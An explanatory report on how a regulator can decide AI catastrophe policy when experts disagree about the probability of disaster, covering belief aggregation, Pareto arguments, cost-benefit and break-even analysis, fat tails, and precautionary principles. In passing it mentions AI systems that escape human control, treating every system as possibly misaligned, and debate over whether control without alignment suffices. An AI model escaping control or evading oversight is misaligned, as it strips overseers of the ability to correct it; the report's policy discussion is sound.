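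For example, suppose a law requires a government laboratory to test the most advanced AI systems. If the laboratory finds dangerous capabilities, a moratorium begins, and if it finds none, developers are exempt from further safety rules for ten years. Campaigners want a moratorium but do not trust one round of tests enough to accept the exemption. Developers want the exemption, but a moratorium would ruin them. The campaigners put the chance that the tests will find danger at 80%, and the developers put it at 20%. The figures below measure how much better or worse each outcome is than having no law.

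| | Campaigners | Developers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that tests find danger | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Value of a moratorium | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Value of an exemption | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Cost of running the tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value of the law | +5 | +5 | −1 |

Everyone supports the law, but a regulator who averages the probabilities and the values expects it to do nothing except cost money, so she rejects it.

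Suppose the regulator instead adopts the campaigners' 80% and gives their interests nine-tenths of the weight. She now expects the law to be worth 3.8 units and approves it. But under another law, the campaigners gain 10 units and the developers lose 30 if the tests find danger, while the campaigners lose 30 and the developers gain 10 if they don't. Both groups expect to gain 2 units from this law, but she expects a loss of 0.4. She can fix this case by changing the weights again, but unless she puts all the weight on one group, somebody can design another law that both groups favor and she rejects.

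According to Mongin, most writers on the theorem would keep expected value for the regulator and give up the Pareto principle. The table gives this view some support, because the two groups cannot both be right about the tests.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer neighbour that is modernising fast. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to a way of life they value. Mongin holds that the international organisation paying for the bridge should give this unanimity no weight, because a preference counts only through the reasons behind it, and here the reasons conflict. In his view the bridge may still be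 a good idea, but the agreement does not show that it is.

One objection is that a government has no right to overrule a whole population. Mongin partly anticipates this by separating the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that decisions are legitimate when they come from the people. A legislature that passes the testing law unanimously has the right to do so, but the vote isn't evidence that the law will leave people better off.

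### Testing an agreement

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, add a condition to the Pareto principle. Everyone affected must prefer the new policy, and there must be at least one probability that, if they all believed it, would lead them all to prefer the policy. When two people bet on the oil price, each expects to win, but the bet fails this test because no shared probability lets both expect a profit. A deal between an inventor who is 90% sure of success and an investor who is 30% sure can pass, because the investor takes on a risk that the inventor cannot bear, and the deal would suit both even if they agreed about the odds.

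The testing law fails because there is no single probability at which both groups gain. The campaigners gain only if the chance of finding danger is above 55%, and the developers only if it is below 45%. The two experts' shared preference for the moderate duty over a coin toss between no duty and a ban passes. The duty's expected loss is 1 + 500p and the coin toss's is 50 + 500p, so the duty is 49 units better whatever p is.

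A regulator can apply the test without knowing anyone's probabilities, as long as she knows what each group stands to gain or lose. That helps if people misreport their beliefs. But the shared probability can be one that nobody holds. Gilboa and colleagues defend this on the ground that everyone might be wrong. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the policy no matter whose probability is used. The duty also passes this test when the alternative is a coin toss.

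Neither test settles whether the regulator should impose the duty, because the sceptic prefers no duty and there is therefore no unanimity to examine. Gilboa and colleagues designed their condition mainly for trade, and they acknowledge that a country deciding whether to use nuclear power must make one choice for everybody. For such choices they point to a 2004 result by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, who showed that if the Pareto principle applies only where people agree on the relevant probabilities, society must average both values and probabilities. This result is a better reason than convenience to use linear pooling, but it does not determine the weights. Even the 1.8% from logarithmic pooling is a weighted average of the two estimates, with about 7% of the weight on the worried expert.

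Danan and colleagues consider people who give a range of probabilities instead of one. Someone prefers a policy *unambiguously* if it is better at every probability in her range. Suppose the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. If the European Commission wants to respect every unambiguous preference both governments share, it must use only the probabilities that both find plausible, from 40% to 50%.

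If the French range were 10% to 30%, the two governments' ranges would not overlap, and the Commission could follow this rule only by ignoring one government. Danan and colleagues therefore offer a weaker condition, which applies only to policies whose possible outcomes everyone values the same way. It allows the Commission to use any probability from 10% to 60%, whether or not the ranges overlap.

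The difference is large for the regulator. Her experts each gave a single number, so there is no overlap, and the weaker condition lets her use any probability from 0.1% to 25%. Each of her three options is best somewhere in that range. If the sceptic had instead given a range of 0.05% to 2% and the worried expert a range of 1% to 40%, their ranges would overlap from 1% to 2%, and the moderate duty is best throughout that overlap.

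The regulator should not rely too heavily on this result. The overlap is narrower than either expert's range, so their disagreement has made her more confident than either of them. The rule also rewards false precision. If the sceptic says 0.1% to 30% and the worried expert insists on exactly 25%, the only shared figure is 25%, and the regulator orders a ban. Experts who admitted their ignorance, as Lohn wants them to, would lose influence to those who did not.

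Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong propose a stricter criterion, which ranks one policy above another only if the first is better at every probability between the experts' estimates. As *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out, this leaves many policies unranked. The criterion cannot rank any two of the regulator's three options, so she would need a further rule, such as maximin or minimax regret, to choose among them.

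### Agreeing on measures alone

Sunstein requires less agreement. He uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people accept a measure without agreeing on why it is right. Courts and legislatures depend on such agreements, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. These agreements make most sense when the underlying dispute looks hard to resolve and a practical problem is urgent.

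Scholars of AI policy have applied the idea to the split between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about far more capable future systems. Both groups might want limits on military AI or on publishing research that criminals could misuse. If they made a joint proposal, policymakers would be less likely to dismiss them as rival interest groups. But the agreement may collapse without warning, because nobody has explored where it ends, and people may agree on a phrase like "responsible development" without ever agreeing on a specific measure.

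Sunstein's and Mongin's views can be reconciled, because different reasons for supporting a policy are not always incompatible. Suppose one group supports incident reporting because it will expose biased systems, and another because it will expose systems that escape human control. Both can be right, and each gets what it wants even if the other is right. Under the testing law, the results must disappoint one group, which will probably then try to repeal the law. The no-betting test can therefore help predict which incompletely theorised agreements will last.

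### What AI experts have agreed on

Two publications from April 2025 took opposite views of AI. *AI 2027* described a rapid transformation of the world, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicted gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why a middle ground between the two is hard to find. That November, however, the online magazine Asterisk published a joint statement by both sides, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It reports that three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

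They nevertheless agreed on a fairly long list of measures:

- Developers of the most advanced systems should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they think their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate systems during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and independent safety researchers should have legal safe harbours.
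- Governments should build the expertise to follow the industry and watch for rapid, secret gains in capability.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

The signatories say that transparency is useful under a variety of worldviews, even if AI never begins to improve itself rapidly. Their agreement is therefore not spurious, because each side supports transparency under the other side's forecast as well as its own, which is roughly what Gayer and colleagues require.

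Other parts of the agreement look less durable. Both sides want more alignment research and say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. But Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help manage the risk, while the *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as systems become far more capable than people. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* explicitly rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough. The two sides also agree about critical systems only for now, because the *AI 2027* team might hand over important decisions to AI once someone had rigorously shown it to be safe. The agreed list contains no licensing scheme, pause, ban, penalties or thresholds, which are the details on which the two sides' probabilities would matter most.

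A more formal exercise found much less support for binding rules. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, ran a three-round Delphi study for RAND in January and February 2025. In it, 24 US-based experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might lead developers to reduce the chance of catastrophe. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the two most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI among the least promising. The experts were unsure whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and they became more doubtful about feasibility as the study went on. They thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

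The two sources agree on disclosure and on safe harbours for researchers, which Romanosky and colleagues recommend as a near-term improvement. They conflict on audits, at least compulsory ones. Some of that conflict may be about politics, because the joint statement described what ought to happen, while the RAND panel also judged what could happen. An expert who thought mandatory audits would work well might still have rated them poorly because she expected Congress to block them. The RAND panel also had only 24 participants, so a different panel might have ranked the measures differently.

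A regulator who adopted only the measures that both groups support would get the reporting half of her moderate duty but not the compulsory testing. Whether reporting alone is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, and the RAND panel was not very optimistic about any of the 11 categories. A disclosure programme that cost a tenth of a unit would have to remove a tenth of the risk to justify its cost at the sceptic's 0.1%, but only one part in 2,500 at the worried expert's 25%.

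## Expected value and cost-benefit analysis

A regulator who compares her options by expected loss is doing a small cost-benefit analysis. American agencies do much larger ones, because presidents since Reagan have ordered them to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that courts have also struck down regulations that paid too little attention to costs and benefits. In 2015 the Supreme Court indicated that agencies may not impose costs that "significantly" exceed the benefits. An American regulator who can't put any figure on a catastrophe may therefore struggle to defend a duty to guard against it.

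### Why calculate

A regulator who uses expected value has to count the harm her own rules do. A ban deprives people of the technology's benefits, which may include lives saved. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites his earlier result that if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year and also reduced mortality, people might reasonably accept a fairly large one-off risk that it would kill everyone.

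Cost-benefit analysis also gives a reason to stop spending. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes half a percentage point of risk, but the second removes only a quarter of a point, so it may not be worth its cost.

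Shulman and Thornley contrast cost-benefit analysis with a policy that treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. Such a policy could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and they expect voters to reject it. Cost-benefit analysis is based on what citizens are willing to pay, so it rarely justifies demanding much more than that. Future generations still count to the extent that living people would pay to protect them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

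Finally, a calculation gives critics something to check. It is hard to argue with an official who just calls a duty "proportionate", but if she writes that it will halve a 1% risk, critics can dispute both the 1% estimate and the predicted reduction.

### A catastrophe in a cost-benefit analysis

In a worked example, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year American programme of vaccine development, pathogen monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

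Analysts put a price on reducing the risk of death by using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's range for this value in 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million.

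| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9, since 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would die | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved on average | 0.055% of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% for ten years | ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Benefit divided by cost | $646 billion ÷ $400 billion | 1.6 |

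Most of these choices make the programme look worse. Shulman and Thornley use the department's lowest value of life and the higher of the White House's two discount rates for agencies, and they ignore everyone outside the United States. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which they think more realistic, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

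The estimated cut in risk is the weak point, because it is the authors' own judgement. They ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of that risk. But someone who put the total at 0.1% would have to believe that the programme removed all of it.

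The $400 billion also covers several measures that an analyst ought to test separately. Most of the money goes to pandemic measures, and Shulman and Thornley offer an argument for these that doesn't depend on the disputed probability. One pandemic as bad as Covid-19 per century means a risk of about 1% a year. If such a pandemic costs the United States $16 trillion, cutting the annual risk by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost. A sceptic about human extinction could accept this argument. AI safety has no comparable record of past disasters from which to estimate the risk.

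### Break-even analysis

With break-even analysis, decision-makers need to judge only whether p is above a threshold, not its exact value. In the example above, $400 billion of spending breaks even if it removes 0.062 percentage points of risk. That is 62% of the risk if the total is 0.1%, but only a four-hundredth of it if the total is 25%. The AI part of the bundle costs at most $10 billion, so it has to remove only about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000. An expert who cannot say whether the risk is 1% or 10% may still be fairly sure that good safety research would reduce it by that much.

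Sunstein recommends the method when uncertainty has limits, as with a regulation whose lowest possible benefit exceeds its cost. In a second example, a new technology imposes costs of $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the costs.

Both examples put limits on the size of the benefits. With a catastrophe, the size of the harm and its probability may both be unknown. Sunstein imagines a technology with benefits of $900 million and a wide range of exceptionally serious harms, to which nobody can assign probabilities. A ban that prevented the harm would break even at a probability of 0.1% if the harm were $900 billion, and at 0.01% if it were $9 trillion. An agency that doesn't know how bad the harm could be doesn't know which break-even probability to use. In his hardest case, the costs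 and benefits each range from zero to $900 billion or much more, and break-even analysis gives no answer.

One way to handle unknown probabilities is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal.

The method can also fail when the agency can calculate its break-even points. The regulator knows hers exactly, but some of her experts put the probability above them and others put it below.

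### How much spending depends on p

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. He assumes that people will develop AI anyway and gives no weight to future generations. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, and δ is the risk of extinction that remains. η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. For a rough lower bound, Jones takes η as 0.01, δ as 1%, and V as 180. The figure for V comes from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life and average annual consumption of about $56,000. Multiplying η, δ, and V gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

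Jones's full model lets the effect of spending change as spending grows. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half the risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Jones solves the model for several levels of risk over about a decade. The last row of this table adds a result for the worried expert's 25%, calculated with his equation.

| Risk over the decade, with no spending | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
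|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 25% | About 48% |

By the same equation, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%. The amount worth spending at first rises much faster than the risk, reaching 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5%. It then rises more slowly than the risk, so quadrupling the risk to 2% less than triples the spending. Disagreement about the risk matters most near the threshold, where a small change in the estimated risk moves spending from zero to several per cent of GDP.

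Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of runs, usually because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. These results depend on his inputs. He treated every risk from 0% to 2% as equally likely, so only one run in 20 used a risk at or below the sceptic's 0.1%. When he raised the upper limit to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP. Treating every value in a range as equally likely is also the kind of assumption that Sunstein calls arbitrary.

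The two analyses disagree more about AI spending than their probabilities would suggest. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school, that the right amount is at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's programme allots about $1 billion a year to AI safety, although they think the risk from AI is at least as high as in Jones's baseline. They priced existing project proposals. Jones assumed that spending well beyond the cost of those projects would keep reducing the risk, but he offers no evidence on the size of the reduction.

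### When the expected loss is infinite

All these calculations treat a catastrophe as one loss of a known size, but the size varies, and the worst cases may be much more likely than the moderate ones would suggest. A distribution with this property has a *fat tail*. Stock prices have a fat tail, unlike human height, which has a thin one, so nobody is 12 feet tall. Phillips-Robins notes that the biggest monthly rise in the S&P 500 since 1871 was 50.3%, when a normal distribution would lead us to expect about 16%.

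The economist Martin Weitzman showed in his dismal theorem that fat tails could make cost-benefit analysis fail. The theorem also assumes that people are averse to risk because a dollar matters more to someone poor than to someone rich. One common formula, which Jones also uses, sets welfare equal to a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption. If c starts at 1, halving it k times reduces welfare by 2ᵏ − 1.

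Now suppose that the probability of k halvings is proportional to 1/k³, which is a fat tail. The expected loss is then proportional to

(2¹ − 1)/1³ + (2² − 1)/2³ + (2³ − 1)/3³ + …

The tenth term is about 1, the twentieth about 131 and the thirtieth about 40,000. The losses grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so the sum is infinite. If the probabilities followed the tail of a normal distribution, they would fall fast enough to keep the sum finite.

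If the theorem applied, the sceptic and the worried expert would both calculate an infinite expected loss, even if the sceptic's probability were a billionth of the expert's. It would follow that society should give up almost all its income to remove the risk. But the regulator could not compare two policies that each left some of the tail in place, because the expected loss would be infinite under both.

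Data can't easily rule out a fat tail. Phillips-Robins cites a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by between 2°C and 5°C, which leaves about a 5% chance of more warming than that. The chance of more than 10°C is less than one in a trillion if the distribution is normal, but could exceed 1% if it has a fat tail. Two scientists could therefore agree on the 90% range but disagree by a factor of ten billion about the probability of the outcome that matters most.

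The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions: the tail must be fat enough, and welfare must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that valued consumption this way would spend almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin, and no society behaves like that. The series above partly supports him. Five halvings would take American consumption from $56,000 a year to $1,750, and ten would take it to about $55, on which nobody could live. The first ten terms add up to only about 5, so the sum is infinite only because of the later terms, where consumption is even lower.

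That makes the worst case extinction, and the analyst has to say how bad extinction is. Any finite answer caps the loss and makes the sum finite, but the choice between policies can then depend on the cap. In the three-option example, suppose everyone accepts the sceptic's 0.1% and disputes only the size of the loss. The regulator should do nothing if the loss is below 2,000 units, impose the moderate duty if it is between 2,000 and 198,000, and order a ban if it is higher.

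Published figures also vary widely. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. Shulman and Thornley's lowest value of life implies a cost of about $1,270 trillion for the American deaths alone in a catastrophe that 4 billion people might survive. Phillips-Robins accepts that any cap is somewhat arbitrary but prefers a cap to giving up on the calculation.

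### Very small probabilities of very large losses

Expected value can cause problems even without a fat tail. Suppose an official can fund either an air pollution programme that will almost certainly save a few thousand lives or research with a minute chance of preventing extinction. If she values humanity's survival highly enough, the research has the higher expected value, however small its chance of success. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. Posner gives the example of particle accelerators, which some scientists suggested might create a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could crush the Earth into a tiny, dense sphere. The chance was extremely small, but multiplied by a large enough loss, it could justify banning accelerators.

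Most people's instinct is to reject a policy with a tiny chance of saving a vast number of lives in favor of one that is certain to save a single life, but a well-known argument makes this awkward to defend. A policy with a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than one that is certain to save one life. A third policy, with the chance multiplied by 0.99999 again, seems better than the second, at least if it would save enough additional lives. If each policy in such a sequence is better than the one before, the last should be better than the first. After about 1.4 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, yet by this reasoning the policy is still better than saving one life for certain.

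To resist the conclusion, we have to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" is transitive. Capping value is a way to reject a step, because once the number of lives is so large that more of them add almost nothing, no increase in the number can make up for the lost probability. This again raises the question of where to put the cap.

Phillips-Robins prefers to attack the probabilities. A sensible official starts with a *prior*, meaning a view of what policies usually achieve, and gives less weight to a claim the more uncertain it is. Suppose her prior is a normal distribution in which policies save zero lives on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Someone tells her that a policy will save X lives, and the standard error of that claim is as large as X itself. By Bayes' rule, she should expect the policy to save

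100X / (100 + X²) lives.

If the claim is 10 lives, she should expect 5. If it is 100, she should expect about 1, and if it is 1,000, about 0.1. Past a certain point, larger claims make the policy less attractive. This is a good answer to someone who simply asserts an enormous benefit, but it relies on a thin-tailed prior. A fat-tailed prior would discount large claims less. The worried expert could also object that ordinary policies are the wrong comparison for a technology that might surpass human intelligence.

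A blunter reply is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. American agencies sometimes do this, and the Supreme Court has allowed it for small, uncertain risks in some circumstances. With a cutoff of one in 10,000, the policy at about step 921,000 in the series counts as worthless, even though its chance of producing an astronomical benefit is only slightly lower than the previous policy's. The result also depends on how an agency describes the risk. It could divide a 0.1% risk into 20 scenarios of 0.005% each and ignore them all.

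Neither expert's estimate of p is small enough to raise these problems by itself. They are more likely to arise when the regulator assesses a single rule, because that rule might change the total risk by one part in a million.

### Circular A-4

Partly to deal with such cases, Phillips-Robins proposed amending Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies on analysing regulations. Under his amendment, agencies would apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks and account for fat tails. When the result relies on uncertain estimates of very low probabilities and very large losses or benefits, they would also have to justify the policy in words.

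He gives two reasons for the second requirement. First, fat tails and fanaticism can both produce strange results, so he treats the numbers as a sign of the direction policy should take. Second, he thinks officials decide better when they have to explain themselves, because they consult more experts and give Congress and the public something to challenge. He worries about agencies that ignore catastrophic risks, but also about reviewers who demand more certainty than anyone can have.

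A written justification could stop a regulator from banning accelerators because of one speculative paper. It wouldn't help much with AI, where sceptics and worried experts can both write plausible justifications.

The circular covers only formal rulemaking, so Phillips-Robins added non-binding principles for other decisions. Under these principles, agencies should not ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary cutoff. He also drafted an executive order that would require agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field, including experts' probability estimates.

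The budget office did revise the circular in November 2023. LawAI, the institute that published Phillips-Robins's paper, had asked for the revision to cover catastrophic and existential risks. In the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered the office to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 version. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 text, which Sunstein quotes, suggests that agencies short of data might consider deferring a decision, though it warns that delay also has costs.

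White House review of agency rules still requires cost-benefit analysis. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Speck (2026) quotes two tax experts who want an exemption because the method doesn't account for who gains and who bears the costs. But cost-benefit analysis has lost influence. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) object that the administration has told agencies to repeal or cut back rules that no statute requires, regardless of their costs and benefits.

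In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of some air pollution rules, saying the figures suggested too much certainty. But if an uncertain benefit is left out, anyone comparing dollar totals may count it as zero. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the agency's legal duties remain the same, because the Clean Air Act requires it to regulate without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health. Congress could write a law on catastrophic risks the same way, but the regulator would then need another way to decide how strict to be.

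## Precautionary principles

A precautionary principle is an alternative to weighing costs against benefits. It is a rule for acting against a serious threat before scientists have established how likely it is. The idea goes back to West Germany in the 1970s, where lawmakers banned substances that they only suspected of killing forests and polluting seas. Asbestos is a standard example of what can happen without such a rule. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease. In such cases, proof often came too late to prevent severe damage, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains.

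### The parts of a principle

Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, breaks every version of the principle into a harm condition (how bad the threat must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence for it must be) and a recommended precaution (what should then happen). Some versions also state who bears the burden of proof. The table compares the 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference on the environment; the 1998 Wingspread statement, from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists; and the European Commission's communication of 2000.

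| | Rio | Wingspread | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Dangerous effects on health or the environment that may breach the EU's chosen level of protection |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Cause and effect not fully established | A preliminary scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern |
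| Response | No postponing of cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, after an open process that looks at all the alternatives | Proportionate measures, after a look at costs and benefits, with later review |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On whoever proposes the activity | Decided case by case |

Rio is the weakest of these. It stops a government from citing scientific uncertainty as its reason for delay, but the sceptic in the three-option example objects instead that the moderate duty costs more than it saves. The term "cost-effective" doesn't resolve that objection either, because Rio sets no target, and in American practice, as Phillips-Robins explains, cost-effectiveness analysis is used to find the cheapest way to reach a target already set.

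Sunstein has called such weak versions trivial, since everyone already accepts that governments may act without complete proof. Steel replies that they exclude any decision rule that leads to paralysis when the science is uncertain. Cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, so in his view an agency should not rely on it when none are available. People do use uncertainty to argue against regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that unreliable forecasts should not be a basis for restricting AI, which comes close to the reasoning that Rio forbids.

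The Wingspread statement is much stronger, mainly because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. When experts disagree widely, the side that bears this burden loses. Suppose a firm may proceed only if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.2%, and two equally well-qualified experts estimate it at 25% and 0.1%. The firm cannot prove that the probability is below the threshold, and a regulator cannot prove that it is above. Much then depends on the standard of proof. Critics often assume that a firm would have to prove absolute safety, but a legislature could require much less, such as a safety case that independent reviewers find convincing.

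The burden of proof also affects whether firms study the risks of their products. A firm that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, while a firm that may sell until someone proves harm has a reason not to. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposes sharing the burden, so that opponents of an activity would have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and its proponents would have to supply information before they got approval. The regulator's testing and reporting duty could work similarly.

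The Commission's version gives officials the most discretion, which has its own dangers. Majone (2002) points out that even the Commission admits governments could use the principle to disguise protectionism. He adds that the European treaty mentioned the principle only in the title on the environment and never defined it.

### Gardiner's core principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a version of the precautionary principle that would be hard to reject. In his opening example, which Sunstein quotes, you either receive $100 or are shot if you choose option A, and either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist if you choose option B. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B looks sensible. It is also the choice under maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. But if the chance of being shot were one in ten million and B almost always led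 to the slap, A might be better.

Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

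He adds that the threats must be realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance. Rawls regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree.

Anyone who distrusts estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe will think the first condition holds, and extinction clearly satisfies the third. The second is much more doubtful. Sunstein warns that maximin has serious problems when avoiding the worst case also eliminates large benefits or "miracles", and people expect both from AI. Jones thinks people might reasonably risk extinction for fast growth and lower mortality, and anyone who would do so cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. For a patient with a fatal disease that AI might help to cure, the guaranteed minimum is death from that disease.

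Climate policy fits the condition better. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares the worst outcomes of acting and not acting on climate change. If the precautions turn out to be unnecessary, society has wasted money that it could have spent on something better. If society takes no precautions and the worst happens, survival may become very difficult. Unnecessary precautions against AI could cause deaths as well as waste money.

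The economist Jonathan Aldred takes the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On this reading, the condition could still hold for AI even if AI's benefits were enormous, as long as life without them was acceptable. But anyone who accepts this reading must also accept that no number of cures could justify any realistic risk of extinction, and that Jones's calculation, which trades one against the other, is mistaken.

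Whether the condition holds also depends on the precaution. The moderate duty costs only 1 unit, so the regulator gives up little by imposing it, but it leaves half the risk in place and so guarantees no acceptable minimum. The ban guarantees one if it works, but costs a hundred times as much. A narrow prohibition can do better on both counts. For example, the two sides in the Asterisk statement agreed that AI systems should be kept from autonomous control of nuclear weapons. This prohibition sacrifices very little and completely closes off one route to catastrophe.

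Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If the regulator's ban cost 1 unit instead of 100, it would break even with doing nothing at a 0.1% probability of catastrophe. The sceptic would be indifferent, anyone with a higher estimate would want the ban, and the regulator wouldn't need a precautionary principle. Once the ban becomes expensive, Gardiner's core case gives her no reason to keep using maximin instead of some other rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the idea of a core and argues that a handful of practices in navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

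Gardiner's conditions still help locate a disagreement. He thinks that disputes about climate precautions are really about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable. The sceptic and the worried expert could discuss how much society would lose without more advanced AI, and might even agree, without first settling p.

Sunstein also considers a version that applies where precautions are expensive, which he calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Governments would take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks even if nobody could assign a probability to the worst case. This version drops the requirement that the lost gains matter little. Sunstein is wary of it because the steps may be costly or create new risks. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols has a principle with almost the same name. Its eight conditions cover what counts as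 a catastrophe, what people must know about it and which precautions are appropriate, but its accompanying procedure includes assessing how likely the harms are under different scenarios.

### When every option is risky

Sunstein's best-known objection is to a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this version can forbid every option, including regulation itself, because regulating can also create risks. Closing nuclear plants may mean burning more coal, for example, while leaving them open risks an accident. Banning advanced AI might push the work into countries with weaker safeguards, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions would probably increase existential risk.

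The economist Alan Randall replies that hardly anyone defends this version. Most statements of the principle cover only severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This answer works well for saccharin or a food dye but less well for AI, because people on both sides claim that the other side's policy raises the risk of extinction. As Steel points out, requiring a threshold of evidence doesn't remove the contradiction if the evidence that the precaution would cause harm also meets the threshold.

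Steel rejects two other solutions. One is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision, so that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics against infection need not think about resistant bacteria. He sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm. The other is to say that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. But regulating is itself an action that can cause harm, so this would count against the regulator.

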